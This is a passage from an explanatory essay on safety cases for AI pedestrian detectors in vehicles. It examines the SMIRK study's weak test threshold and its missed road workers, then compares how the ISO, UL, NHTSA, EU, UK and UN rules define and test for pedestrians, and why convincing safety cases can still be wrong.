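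The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the 50-centimetre limit. SMIRK raised too many false alarms without the anomaly detector, but the engineers concluded that it met every requirement once the detector was included.

SMIRK's written requirement was that in 99% of five-image runs, the system should miss a pedestrian no more than once. The test allowed 3% of runs to fail instead of 1%. SMIRK failed 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

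A more serious problem is that SMIRK may have exceeded the 7% limit on missed pedestrians for one figure, the road worker. The anomaly detector caused SMIRK to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres of the car in 2,762 more images. The road worker, the only man in the final test, accounted for 2,546 of them. If he appeared within 50 metres about as often as the boy did, SMIRK missed him in nearly 9% of those images. The average for all three figures was only 3.2% because the system rarely missed the other two. Borg and colleagues checked the boy separately as the most difficult case, and his miss rate was only 0.8%.

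The probable cause is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The anomaly detector, which was added to prevent false alarms, rejected anything that didn't resemble its training data, including a road worker. In effect, the system counted people as pedestrians only if they looked like the three simulated adults in those images.

SMIRK was designed for a car with a human driver, which partly explains this trade-off. The team reasoned that a driver could still brake if the system missed a pedestrian, but could do nothing about a sudden false stop. A driverless car would have no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so developers would need to weigh the two errors differently.

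The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. Three starting positions, three distances, six pedestrian figures and several speeds and angles gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team ran 25, chosen so that every pair of settings would occur at least once. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25, including four with the road worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Those two runs counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, not to avoid the collision.

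In one of those collisions, the person was 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (36 mph), and the car hit them at almost full speed. Hard braking could have slowed the car noticeably in the second or so before they met, and the paper doesn't explain why the car barely slowed.

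Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulated scenery hardly varied, so the detector got little training in ignoring things that aren't people. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. SMIRK also missed about 22% of people who were partly outside the camera's view. Even with these limits, a safety case for one pedestrian on an empty road needed 34 separate pieces of documentation. A city robotaxi has to deal with crowds, rain, parked vans and people in wheelchairs, and the safety argument for each has to be consistent with the others.

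### What the standards cover

Four standards are the most relevant to this work. The table gives the year in which each first appeared in full.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Whether a design that works as specified is good enough for traffic |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards caused by functional insufficiency or foreseeable misuse | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
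| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and safety evidence | Numerical limits for a particular detector |
| UL 4600 (2020) | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | A pass mark for how well it drives |

ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but the standard deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Investigators did not trace the Tempe crash or the San Francisco crash to a malfunction, so a company could have followed the standard carefully and still had both crashes.

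ISO 21448 deals with that kind of failure. Abrecht and colleagues explain its model as a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a functional insufficiency, a component gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In SMIRK's case, the triggering condition is a person in work clothes, the insufficiency is an anomaly detector trained on too few kinds of people, the wrong output is a rejected detection, and the dangerous behaviour is failing to brake. This chain helps engineers choose where to intervene. They could add road workers to the training data, or change the software so that the car still slows down for an unfamiliar object in its path.

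The standard also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from situations nobody has thought of is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles after release for new risks. It doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow it and choose different levels.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas in both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the kind of work that Gauerhof and colleagues did by hand, such as deriving requirements for training data, but developers still have to choose the numbers.

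UL 4600 has the widest scope. Koopman, who criticized Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, led the drafting. The standard lists topics for a safety case, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires independent assessment and continued measurement after release. A team can use the lists to find something it has overlooked, which helps with the semantic gap, but it can still address every topic poorly.

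None of the four standards defines "pedestrian" in a way that an engineer could use to test a detector. That is reasonable for general standards, since a mining truck and a robotaxi encounter different people. The definition is therefore left to whoever writes the requirements for a particular vehicle. If nobody writes one, the training data determines what the detector treats as a pedestrian.

### Who counts in vehicle regulations

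Governments could settle the question by writing a definition into the rules for approving vehicles. Mostly they have specified a test instead.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, in daylight and in darkness. Most car makers must comply by September 2029. The tests use adult and child mannequins that stand in the road, move along it or cross it. In one test, the child mannequin emerges from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, although young children can run twice as fast.

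None of the mannequins uses a wheelchair, pushes a bicycle or lies in the road. A manufacturer may design its system to detect such people, but the system can pass the test without detecting them. In practice, two mannequins define the pedestrian for this test, much as three simulated adults did for SMIRK. Using mannequins gives every manufacturer the same test and lets an outsider repeat it. Regulators could widen the definition by adding more mannequins without losing this advantage.

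American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards but does not approve each new model before sale.

European countries usually require approval first. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use the same 5 km/h pedestrian in their collision tests. A separate EU vehicle safety regulation defines "vulnerable road users" as non-motorised road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, as well as riders of powered two-wheelers. This is closer to the definition based on who could be injured, but it doesn't define "pedestrian". Read literally, the definition covers someone in a manual wheelchair more clearly than someone in a motorised one.

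Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard covers wheelchair users and fallen pedestrians without listing them, because a careful driver would stop for both. But whoever turns it into tests will have to decide which people to include in them. The Act also makes an authorised company responsible for how each vehicle drives, which narrows the responsibility gap. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

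UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, but only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Member countries have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft relies heavily on safety cases, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. The manufacturer would therefore largely decide how to define a pedestrian, and an approval authority would have to question that definition.

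### How a convincing safety case can be wrong

Regulators who rely on safety cases need to recognise bad ones, which can be difficult. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A long document with hundreds of references can also look thorough while missing a critical hazard.

This has happened in aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must already be safe.

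Machine learning adds a technical reason for false confidence. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, point out that test data often share the biases of the training data. If both leave out road workers, the test score will be excellent. They express the claim that a safety case has to support roughly as

P(the output meets the requirement, given that the assumptions hold) > target

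A test measures this probability only for the images it uses. To extend the result to the street, the developers must also argue that those images are representative and would reveal the important faults.

The researchers demonstrated the problem by examining a pedestrian detector's internal activations. They found groups of activations that responded to the lower half of the body in more than 80% of ordinary images, but in no more than 25% after the researchers covered that half. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on legs. The result is consistent with Khoshkdahan and colleagues' finding that detectors miss many more people whose ankles, knees or hips are hidden.

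Defenders of safety cases can reply that independent reviewers should catch such mistakes. The evidence from SMIRK is mixed. A separate group of engineers tested the detector and the paper was peer reviewed, but the published version still contains both the change from 1% to 3% and the unexamined result for the road worker. However, Borg and colleagues published their requirements and detailed results, so anyone can find these problems, which a reviewer given only a summary could not do. Independence also isn't enough by itself. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod safety case's independent adviser for failing to do the job properly.

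Another reply is that developers can correct a safety case once vehicles are in use. *Mind the Gaps* recommends comparing data from the road with the assumptions in the original argument and updating it when they differ. This works well for failures that leave a record. If SMIRK were in real cars, it could save an image each time it rejected a detection, and someone reviewing a few hundred of them would probably notice the road workers.

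Monitoring is much weaker when the software fails to detect something. If a car passes a metre from a person it hasn't detected, it will record an uneventful trip. To find such cases, the developer needs an independent source of evidence, such as a lidar track with no matching camera detection, a more powerful detector that re-examines the recordings later, or a complaint from the person. Each of these sources also misses some cases, and the near misses that none of them records will make the safety case look stronger than it is.

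Recalls are another check, with the advantage that a regulator can demand evidence from the company. But a recall normally starts after the public has been exposed to the defect. It can also fail to fix the problem, which is why NHTSA is now examining Waymo's school bus recall. Even so, recalls add to the specification, as Waymo's did by ranking the duty to stay stopped above getting out of the bus's way.

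Developers can make all three checks more effective by stating in advance what results would disprove their claims. UL 4600 encourages this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. SMIRK's developers could have claimed that the anomaly detector rejects fewer than one in 1,000 images of any group of people, and named road workers as one of the groups. SMIRK's test results would then have disproved the claim before the system left the simulator.
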